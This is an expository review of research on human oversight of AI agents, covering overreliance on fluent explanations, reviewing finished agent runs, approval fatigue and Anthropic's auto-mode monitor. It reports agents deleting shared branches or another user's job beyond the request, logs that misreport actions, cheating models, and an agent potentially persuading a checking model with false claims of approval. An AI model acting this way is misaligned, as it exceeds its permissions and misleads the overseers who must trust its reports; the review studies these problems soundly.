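Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Kim and colleagues argue that people without the time or knowledge to check an explanation rely on surface features such as fluency. When their participants rated how well each response justified its answer, explanations for right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and those for wrong answers scored 5.51. Readers evidently could not tell good support from bad, although they might have had the same difficulty with less fluent text.

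Park and colleagues tested something close to fluency by changing how certain the reasoning sounded. They added words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" to others. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed between versions.

These percentages seem to cover sound reasoning as well as flawed, because they average about 46%, while people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed reasoning. If so, a confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors in any reasoning, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. Either change would cause people to miss more mistakes.

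An explanation's content matters as well as its style. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who judged news articles with an AI became more confident even when the AI's label differed from the reference label. Explanations that pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article influenced them most. The experiment did not establish whether such evidence persuaded people because it read well or because it was relevant. None of these studies varied fluency while keeping the content and level of certainty fixed, so fluency is the least directly supported of the four accounts.

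### When checking costs more than it seems worth

On the remaining account, overreliance is a choice and not a lapse in judgment. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In symbols, a person checks when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance they give to the AI being wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L is what the mistake would cost them, and C is the cost of checking.

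Suppose, with invented figures, that the aquarium family thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent's price comparison is wrong. If it is wrong, a check would reveal the mistake 90% of the time, and buying the wrong tickets would waste $60. Checking is worth 0.10 × 0.90 × $60 = $5.40. Repeating the whole comparison takes 20 minutes, which costs $6.67 if the family values its time at $20 an hour, so it doesn't check. But if the reasoning shows that the agent guessed the youth price, looking up that one price is well worth it, because it takes only a minute, which costs about 33 cents.

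An explanation can also discourage a quick check by making the AI seem more reliable. If confident reasoning lowered the family's estimate of p to 0.5%, even the one-minute check would be worth only 27 cents, and they would skip it. The other accounts fit into the same calculation, because a sign of competence, a welcome conclusion or a fluent paragraph can each lower the estimate of p.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Following the path takes much less effort than solving a large maze, but only a little less than solving a small one.

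The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. When the AI instead gave the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which were tedious to follow, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. This counts against the idea that any explanation reassures people, since the directions should then have increased overreliance. It fits the fluency account, though, because the directions were not fluent.

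People accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when the mistake was obvious. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent.

The maze task provides strong evidence that effort matters, but it is a favorable setting for explanations. Every wrong path contained a visible error that participants could check without outside knowledge. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by not naming the AI and by calling its answers "suggestions". A real agent's reasoning may obscure the mistake and still sound persuasive.

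Many people also don't check an answer even when its sources are a click away. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. On questions that Theta got wrong, even people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups rather than the effect of the sources.

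### How more information can hide a mistake

A display can also use up the attention a person needs to notice a problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both groups saw the same estimates, so any difference between them came from the display.

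One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which made the price unreasonably high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula, and therefore the cause of the error, corrected the price less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 participants and lower prices.

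A general increase in trust does not explain well why people who saw the model's formula corrected its price for a strange apartment less. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw a more complex model's estimates without its formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the strange apartment. In their fourth experiment, with 800 participants, they told some people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The group that saw the formula again corrected the price less without this message, but no longer did significantly worse with it.

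The harm did not appear in the third experiment, which had 1,000 participants. In that experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look at the apartment first. They also saw their earlier estimate when they gave their final one, so they may have started from it instead of the model's. The harm from transparency therefore depends on how people approach the task as well as on what the display contains.

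An agent's raw reasoning is far longer than a formula with two numbers. The family might follow several paragraphs about membership tiers and forget to ask whether a two-year-old needs a ticket. Paying people more to be careful might not solve this, because they may believe they are already checking.

### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check. For example, a person can check a path through a maze by following it. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but not whether its verdict is right.

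Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. One of the five tasks also came from a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier counted among studies where people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone.

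According to the maze experiments, verification must also take little effort compared with doing the task or accepting the answer. Two of Theta's wrong answers show the difference.

One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta said yes, and its explanation gave Brazil's population as over 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million. A reader can check this with one division:

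213 ÷ 430 = 0.495

The explanation's own figures contradict its answer, because 213 million is about half of 430 million, and two-thirds would be about 287 million. One participant replied, "213 isn't two thirds of 430." Readers can catch this error without knowing either population beforehand, but they would have had to look up both to check a bare "yes".

The other question was whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. Theta said they do, giving figures of 3,000 to 4,000 for gorillas and 1,000 to 2,000 for humans, and added that dense fur keeps gorillas warm. The midpoints are 3,500 and 1,500, a ratio of about 2.3, so the arithmetic supports the answer. But the two species have a similar number of hairs per square inch. Rereading the explanation carefully would not reveal this, and might make the answer more convincing. The reader has to find a reliable figure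 elsewhere, which is about as much work as answering the question without Theta. The sources may not make this easier. One participant who received some complained that none mentioned gorillas.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with an AI's explanation and the evidence shown side by side, and some found errors by comparing the two. But people reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1% of the time) than when it was right (55.5%).

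Fok and Weld consider the faithfulness of an explanation largely irrelevant to such decisions, but this is only partly true for an agent. Faithful reasoning can show that the agent guessed a price, which is easy to check, while an explanation written afterward might omit the guess. But if the agent misread the price, its faithful reasoning is no easier to check than the gorilla answer.

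## Reviewing an agent's work after it has finished

An explanation helps most when people can use it to verify an answer with little effort. A finished agent run is harder to verify than a single answer because it contains many steps, and the user may not have watched any of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this situation with Magentic-UI, the browser agent from the aquarium task. These are the closest evidence on how people check agents. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents, so ordinary users might well do worse.

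### The standard display

Magentic-UI's standard display shows the plan, a description of each action and a summary of each group of actions. It also shows a live view of the browser and screenshots from the run beside this text, and a final answer at the end. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they could not watch any of them closely.

The aquarium comparison had the worst results. Ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had guessed the youth price. Three participants noticed the guess, but the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and they didn't agree on which to use. One wanted the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Only two participants realized this, one because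 Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

In the second task, the agent had to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. One of ten results was fully correct, five were wrong, and the other four were reasonable answers the researchers had not expected. In most of the wrong runs, the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the page. One participant saw that the agent had found five of the six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

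The third task, ordering a pizza, went well in eight of nine completed attempts. In the ninth, the miscounted order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries and believed the log, which listed three items, over the browser, which showed two. The log was wrong, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

Such mismatches may be common. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was describing one action when the screenshot showed another. Participants typically compared the final screenshot with what they expected, which would probably have revealed the missing item.

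Nine of the twelve Magentic-UI participants complained that the text, plans and screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Much of this material may be unnecessary for checking a result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by another browser agent and judged only 297 of the 1,177 steps, about a quarter, necessary to verify the answers. The rest included scrolling, failed attempts and unproductive searches.

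### Three ways to summarize a finished run

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a summary would make errors easier to find. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study. They reviewed finished runs and said whether the result was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information available. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

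- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows.
- A summary with citations explained the answer in a short text. Clicking an underlined phrase opened a screenshot.
- A list of requirements and assumptions began with a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right. It then listed choices the agent had made that the user had not specified, such as assuming that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

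All three kinds of summary linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full record was always available beside them. Each participant saw two wrong results and one right one with each kind of summary. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time on a wrong result |
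|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

The list did best, but the study was exploratory and the ranking is uncertain. The study tested each kind of summary on its own three tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. Even if every judgment were independent, the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the list would have a 95% interval from about −2 to 54 points.

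The scoring also varied, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response for only some tasks. These included both wrong results shown with citations, but only one of the two wrong results shown with each of the other summaries. Someone who gives that response avoids accepting a wrong result but doesn't identify the mistake, so these percentages may be higher than the catch rates.

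The list was also slow to use. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the list, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They estimated that doing the tasks themselves would take about seven minutes on average, but reviewing the agent's results with the list took almost nine. The review times include thinking aloud and writing an explanation, so people would be faster in everyday use. Still, few people will check an agent's work if checking takes about as long as doing the task.

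Participants liked the list best on average and the full record least. But among eight participants asked which display would best help them check a result, the full record came first because of its detail. People may therefore avoid the display they consider most useful for checking.

### How a reasonable process made wrong results convincing

Six of the twelve participants justified accepting a wrong result by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another thought the process was similar to what they would have done.

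This judgment can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Imagine a flowchart of the aquarium task with four boxes: find the day ticket prices, find the annual pass prices, multiply the ticket cost by four visits, and compare. Most people would approve of this plan, but the mistake was in how the agent carried it out. The agent guessed the youth price in the first step, and that box would look the same whether the agent had found the price, misread it or made it up.

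A flowchart can help users notice when an agent has skipped a whole step. One task asked for Yellowstone hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant expected the agent to check whether each reviewer had a child, and correctly rejected a result because "the flow of making decisions was missing a criteria".

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger support for showing the process as a diagram. Its 20 participants judged the agent's work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with a detailed graph of the run and 7 of 23 without it. The graph helped most when the agent had sent articles to the wrong destinations, because the connections between steps showed the error. It helped little when the agent had mistaken a fictional town for a European one, because the steps looked normal. Every run contained an error, so the graph could have helped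 partly by making people more suspicious in general.

Like the empty explanations in the previous section, evidence can raise people's confidence before they examine it. Four participants in the second Magentic-UI study accepted a wrong result partly because the display offered support for it. One wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Five participants did not look at every screenshot when several supported the same point.

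The list of requirements and assumptions may have done better because it starts from what the user asked for. Users can compare each requirement with the result instead of following and approving each step the agent took. One participant preferred the list because it "showed what it seemed to be unable to find", while the other two summaries suggested more confidence than the run justified. But others found it hard to connect the separate items to what the agent had done, and one said the context was "very torn apart".

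### A redesigned display

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into the full record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent's record showed it was met, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if something contradicted it. Users could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot, or follow links to the websites.

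Twelve new participants each reviewed four results with this display and four with the standard one. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per result. They said whether each result was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one. The paper does not give separate catch and false alarm rates, but only certain counts fit its averages. For example, with the standard display, the average times for the four possible outcomes reproduce the overall average if participants caught 13 errors, missed 11, wrongly rejected 2 right results and accepted 22:

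(13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 2 × 151.31 + 22 × 208.39) ÷ 48 = 232.87 seconds

The same method gives the counts for the new display.

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
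| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The catch rate did not change, so the whole improvement in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. With the usual correction for rates of 0%, d′ rises from about 1.4 to 2.2. The interval for that increase runs from about −0.7 to 2.3, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

The researchers measured each effect with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and adjusts for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, which they call not meaningful. But its interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study was too small to rule out a considerable benefit or some harm.

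Participants who caught an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new display (g = −0.65). This is the most promising result for designers, because people may check more often if checking takes less time. But the interval for g (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so there may be no difference in speed, and the comparison covers only the errors that participants found.

The increase in confidence after missed errors was larger (g = 0.85), although its interval (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero. With the standard display, people were much less sure about the wrong results they accepted than about the right ones (averages of 3.64 and 5.05), so someone who rechecked whenever they felt unsure could have found some of the missed errors. With the new display, the averages were 4.82 for wrong results and 4.71 for right ones, so users could no longer rely on feeling unsure to tell them which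 results to recheck.

The green check marks may have contributed to this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added them by hand based on the agent's own record, even where they knew the record was wrong. A check mark therefore meant only that the agent had reported meeting a requirement. The pizza order would have received check marks for all three items, although one was missing from the cart. A product would need software to add the marks, which could introduce further mistakes.

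Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to verify. Nine of the twelve checked details such as arithmetic, and several compared the screenshots with the text, but people who made these checks sometimes missed errors elsewhere. For example, correct multiplication can make the final figure seem right even if one of the prices is wrong.

Every participant in the three studies could read the agent's full record. Without a group that saw only the result, the studies can compare ways of presenting the record but cannot show whether having it helped. In the third study, many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, and they might have caught as many errors with only the final answer and a search engine. The text was also mostly the agent's account of its actions, so the results do not directly apply to raw reasoning.

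The study conditions probably led participants to check more than they would in ordinary use. In the second and third studies, participants had no other work to do and knew their job was to judge the results. Several said they would make less effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Apart from the pizza order, the assigned tasks involved looking up information, so mistakes did no damage and users could correct them afterward. If an agent sends a wrong payment, a user who finds the mistake in a later review may be unable to reverse it.

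### Reading the agent's account and checking the evidence

The source of the information on the screen matters. In the pizza order, the model wrote the sentence about three items, while the website displayed the cart, so users could find the mistake only by looking at the page itself. The same is true of a misread price.

People may have to guess what an agent did if they aren't shown evidence of it. In a study of 92 students, *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested web tasks with and without the relevant parts of each page highlighted. Without the highlights, 15% of participants said they could not confirm what the agent had done. One of them assumed the third item in a shopping cart was the orange the agent was supposed to buy, but acknowledged they could not see it.

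Having evidence available is not enough, because people also have to compare it with something. Wu and colleagues used screen recordings to classify how their participants reviewed the agent's work:

| What participants did | Sessions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Looked only at the final output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the graph of the run | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both but did not compare them | 4 of 8 |
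| Compared different sources of information | 17 of 23 |

Comparing sources included checking the output against the original request, or running a step again to see whether the result matched. This was associated with better judgments even without the graph, in 6 of 10 sessions. Participants chose how to review, so those who compared sources may have been more careful and better at finding errors anyway. But the pattern fits the pizza case, where the log and the cart each looked plausible and only comparing them would have shown that one was wrong.

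Screenshots have weaknesses too. Magentic-UI sometimes took one before a page had loaded, or cited text further down a page without scrolling to it, so the screenshot didn't show that text. For the second study, the researchers replaced such screenshots with better ones, so participants had clearer evidence than the agent had recorded. A screenshot can also accurately show an unreliable source, and several participants worried that the agent had taken information from AI-generated summaries on search pages.

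### Showing what the agent did not do

Screenshots and logs cover the pages an agent visited, but the mistake may concern a page it never opened. In five of the ten wrong results in the second and third studies, the agent had left out something it should have found. In three of those five, it reported that nothing matched the request.

For example, one task was to find which members of Apple's board had not held a top executive position at their companies when they joined. The correct answer had three names, and the agent gave only one. A user who checked that name would find it was correct. To discover the mistake, the user would have to check the directors the agent had not named, which means repeating much of the task.

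One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Participants had to rely on trust to judge whether the agent had searched thoroughly. On at least one task, each of the twelve participants in the third study thought that the agent had not been thorough enough, but the display gave them little help in finding out what it had missed.

A display can make some omissions visible by stating what should have been there. In the aquarium task, a requirement to find the youth ticket price could have a yellow question mark because the agent had not found one, which is easier to notice than a guess in the middle of a calculation. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks called for three lists of books, but the prompt left one out and the agent wrote only two. A participant noticed from the graph that "there should be a third branch". Only someone who knew that the task called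 for three lists could see the gap in the graph, because the agent had done what the prompt asked.

A lack of evidence can also be a warning. Zhang, Hwang and Nam describe an agent that answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from what it called "domain knowledge" rather than from any page it had visited. A display of the supporting pages would be empty, so the user would know to check the answer, even though it might still be right.

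Assumptions are harder to cover, because the display has to include choices that neither the user nor the agent discussed. The family couldn't object to the agent ignoring resident prices without knowing that those prices existed, and they could learn this from a list of assumptions only if its writer knew. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their lists by hand, but a product would probably use a model, which could overlook the same alternatives as the agent. Two participants in the third study suspected that a display showing few or no assumptions had missed some.

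A checklist can also miss things the agent did without being asked. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds unrequested items to a shopping cart. Nobody can list every such action in advance, so an agent could meet all the stated requirements and still spend money on something the user did not want. The paper recommends checking the run separately for these side effects. A person doing this would have to read the long record that the checklist was supposed to replace.

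## Stopping an agent before it does harm

To prevent an agent from making a wrong payment, the user has to be watching, notice the risky moment, understand why it is risky, and stop the action before it finishes. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, argues that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

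Users do sometimes notice a mistake and stop the agent in time. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real sessions with coding agents, includes a session where a user asked for a change to a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. This mistake was easy to recognize because installing software has nothing to do with editing a text file. A guessed ticket price is harder to spot because it looks like part of the task.

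### How much time the user has

Agents usually work faster than people read. The median turn in the coding agent Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, an AI wiki that summarizes a February 2026 study by Anthropic. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.

Suppose the aquarium family has told its agent to buy whichever option is cheaper, and the agent takes 45 seconds. The other figures in this example are invented. The agent writes 1,500 words of raw reasoning at a steady pace and pays at the end. It guesses the youth price 600 words in, so the guess appears after 18 seconds, which leaves 27 seconds to react. But a user who reads four words a second, or 240 a minute, reaches the guess much later:

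600 ÷ 4 = 150 seconds

A user reading the full reasoning would reach the guess 105 seconds after the payment was made. A summary a fifth as long, roughly the ratio Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov estimated for GPT-5 mini, would put the guess about 120 words in, if it included the guess at all. The user would reach it after 30 seconds and have 15 seconds to recognize the problem and press stop before the payment.

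| Display | Guess 600 words into the reasoning | Guess 1,200 words into the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | User reads it 105 seconds too late | User reads it 255 seconds too late |
| Summary a fifth as long | User reads it with 15 seconds to spare | User reads it 15 seconds too late |

Even with the summary, the user falls further behind as the turn goes on, so the display is least likely to help users catch mistakes made just before the payment. Skimming only for prices might help a user keep up, but looking away for half a minute would put them further behind.

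If the agent waits for approval before it pays, the outcome no longer depends on how fast the family reads. They can spend five minutes on the reasoning, though they may not bother.

### Actions that users can and can't undo

Waiting before every step would make an agent nearly useless, and most steps don't need it. If the aquarium agent puts the wrong tickets in the cart, the family can remove them, but they can't get their money back once it has bought nonrefundable passes.

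*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes some actions as irreversible, such as sending emails to third parties, making financial transactions, changing live databases and releasing code to live systems. It argues that reviewing these actions afterwards is not enough when the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable. Wasted ticket money probably falls short of that, so a family may depend on whatever safeguards the vendor chooses to build. The paper recommends prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where feasible, and limits that organizations can adjust. It also proposes that an agent continue any work that doesn't depend on the action it is holding back. For example, the agent could look up parking while the ticket payment waits.

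Designers can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts to sent messages, a recycle bin to permanent deletion, and trial runs to real ones. A user who was not watching can then correct a mistake afterward. Under the paper's recommendations, agents could browse with only a log and a later check, but high-impact actions such as transferring money or deleting files would generally require a preview or approval.

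Asking users to confirm only at irreversible points may also save time. In an experiment described on the software blog Changkun, this cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming every step or only the end.

These designs depend on someone knowing which actions are dangerous, which may not be clear from the type of action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server, selected some by matching their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

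Each of those steps looks like tidying up. A user watching live would have had to notice that the list contained remote branches, realize that the agent had read the request too broadly, and act before the delete command ran. In another example, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. As with the youth ticket price, the agent guessed at missing information and carried on. Anthropic does not say in its descriptions whether anyone was watching the agent at the time.

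### Whether anyone is watching

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them every day. They rarely monitored an agent while it ran, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. The few who did look mostly skimmed it. One developer said that around 10% of the time, the agent gave a wrong reason for what it had done but still sounded confident.

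These developers had reasons not to watch, since they split large jobs into small ones that the agent finished quickly and they could test afterward. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. But one developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A live user who interrupts an agent may therefore lose all the work done so far.

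The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents have since become more capable and take on longer tasks, which may have changed these habits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less experience to find oversight even harder.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. The team runs agents under fixed conditions and examines the outputs, logs and failures afterward, rather than watching continuously. Because the team's job is to compare agents, its practice gives little evidence of how scientists would supervise one during their own research.

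Claude Code users also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users in Anthropic's February 2026 study let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. The jc-aiwiki summary puts the figure above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%.

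Experienced users may have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong, which would be a sensible way to supervise. But they may also have set harder tasks, which gave them more to interrupt, and these rates do not measure how many mistakes the interruptions prevented. According to the same summary, the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will follow an agent closely for that long.

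Users can become less attentive after a single success. The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* had 36 programmers complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. In two others, the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. Programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5.

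Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The samples were small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, people were no better at finding hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps only for the next task.

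The experiment also suggests that it is hard to tell from someone's visible activity whether they are supervising well. Programmers who fixed a hidden defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They also took almost twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. A product that treated frequent clicks and messages as a sign of attention could therefore rate the better supervisors as less attentive. However, the programmers had more time than someone watching an agent make a payment, because they were checking finished code that could do no harm until they handed it over.

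*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that as people hand over more work to agents, they lose practice in the skills they need to judge it. If so, today's tests on people who can still do the task themselves may overstate how well they would supervise an agent after several years of using one.

### When people approve every step

An approval prompt keeps the agent from acting before the user answers, so the agent's speed is no longer a problem. But people who answer many prompts may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic earlier reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

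A high approval rate does not show that people are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of all commands. To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

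Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although people who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better.

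If these rates apply here, fewer prompts would help. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them irreversible, and one of those five is dangerous and comes near the end. If the agent asks for approval of every action, the user has about a 5% chance of refusing the dangerous one. If it asks only about the five irreversible actions, the chance rises to about 17%, but the user would still approve the dangerous one about five times out of six.

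Anthropic ran the study in support of auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate test, an earlier version wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

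The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in the kinds of task could partly explain the gap.

In auto mode, the second model receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's reasoning. Anthropic removes the rest so that the agent can't influence the second model to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had already approved something. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the second model was worse at detecting actions that went beyond instructions.

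OpenAI's monitor, by contrast, caught more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning. But cheating models often write down their plans, while overeager ones tend to write sincere justifications, which could make their actions seem more reasonable. Such justifications could also persuade people deciding whether to approve a payment, although neither company tested this with people.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users of these products now see fewer prompts, so they have fewer natural opportunities to stop and read a live display of reasoning.

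Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect a change of mind or a personal preference, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. It does show that users will object when they see something larger than a single command.

### Preventing bad actions and catching them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites to compare four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but users' success in stopping those that occurred did not improve as much. Overall, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how many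 problematic actions users faced than whether they could correct one they could see.

An invented example shows why this is useful to know. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 20 of every 100 tasks and the user stops half of them, which leaves 10. If agreeing on a plan halves the number of harmful actions and the user is no better at stopping them, 5 remain:

10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5

To get the same result from a better display alone, users would have to stop 75% of the original 20:

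20 × (1 − 0.75) = 5

The aquarium family could tell the agent beforehand to stop and ask if any price is missing. That solves the problem if the agent complies, but if it guesses anyway, the family still has to notice the guess.

Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognize when a risky moment needed their judgment. No strategy scored best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences between situations were in trust.

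Plans can mislead users as well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. Users who took part could repair poor plans and fix errors during execution, which improved the results. But taking part did not make their trust match whether the outcome was right, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them.

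User involvement also increased mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks. A user who edits a sound plan can introduce a mistake. The tasks were simulations, so nobody lost money by approving a bad payment. People might be more careful with their own money.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, a spreadsheet agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it highlights the cells involved and shows the formula. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or try a different approach and keep the original for comparison.

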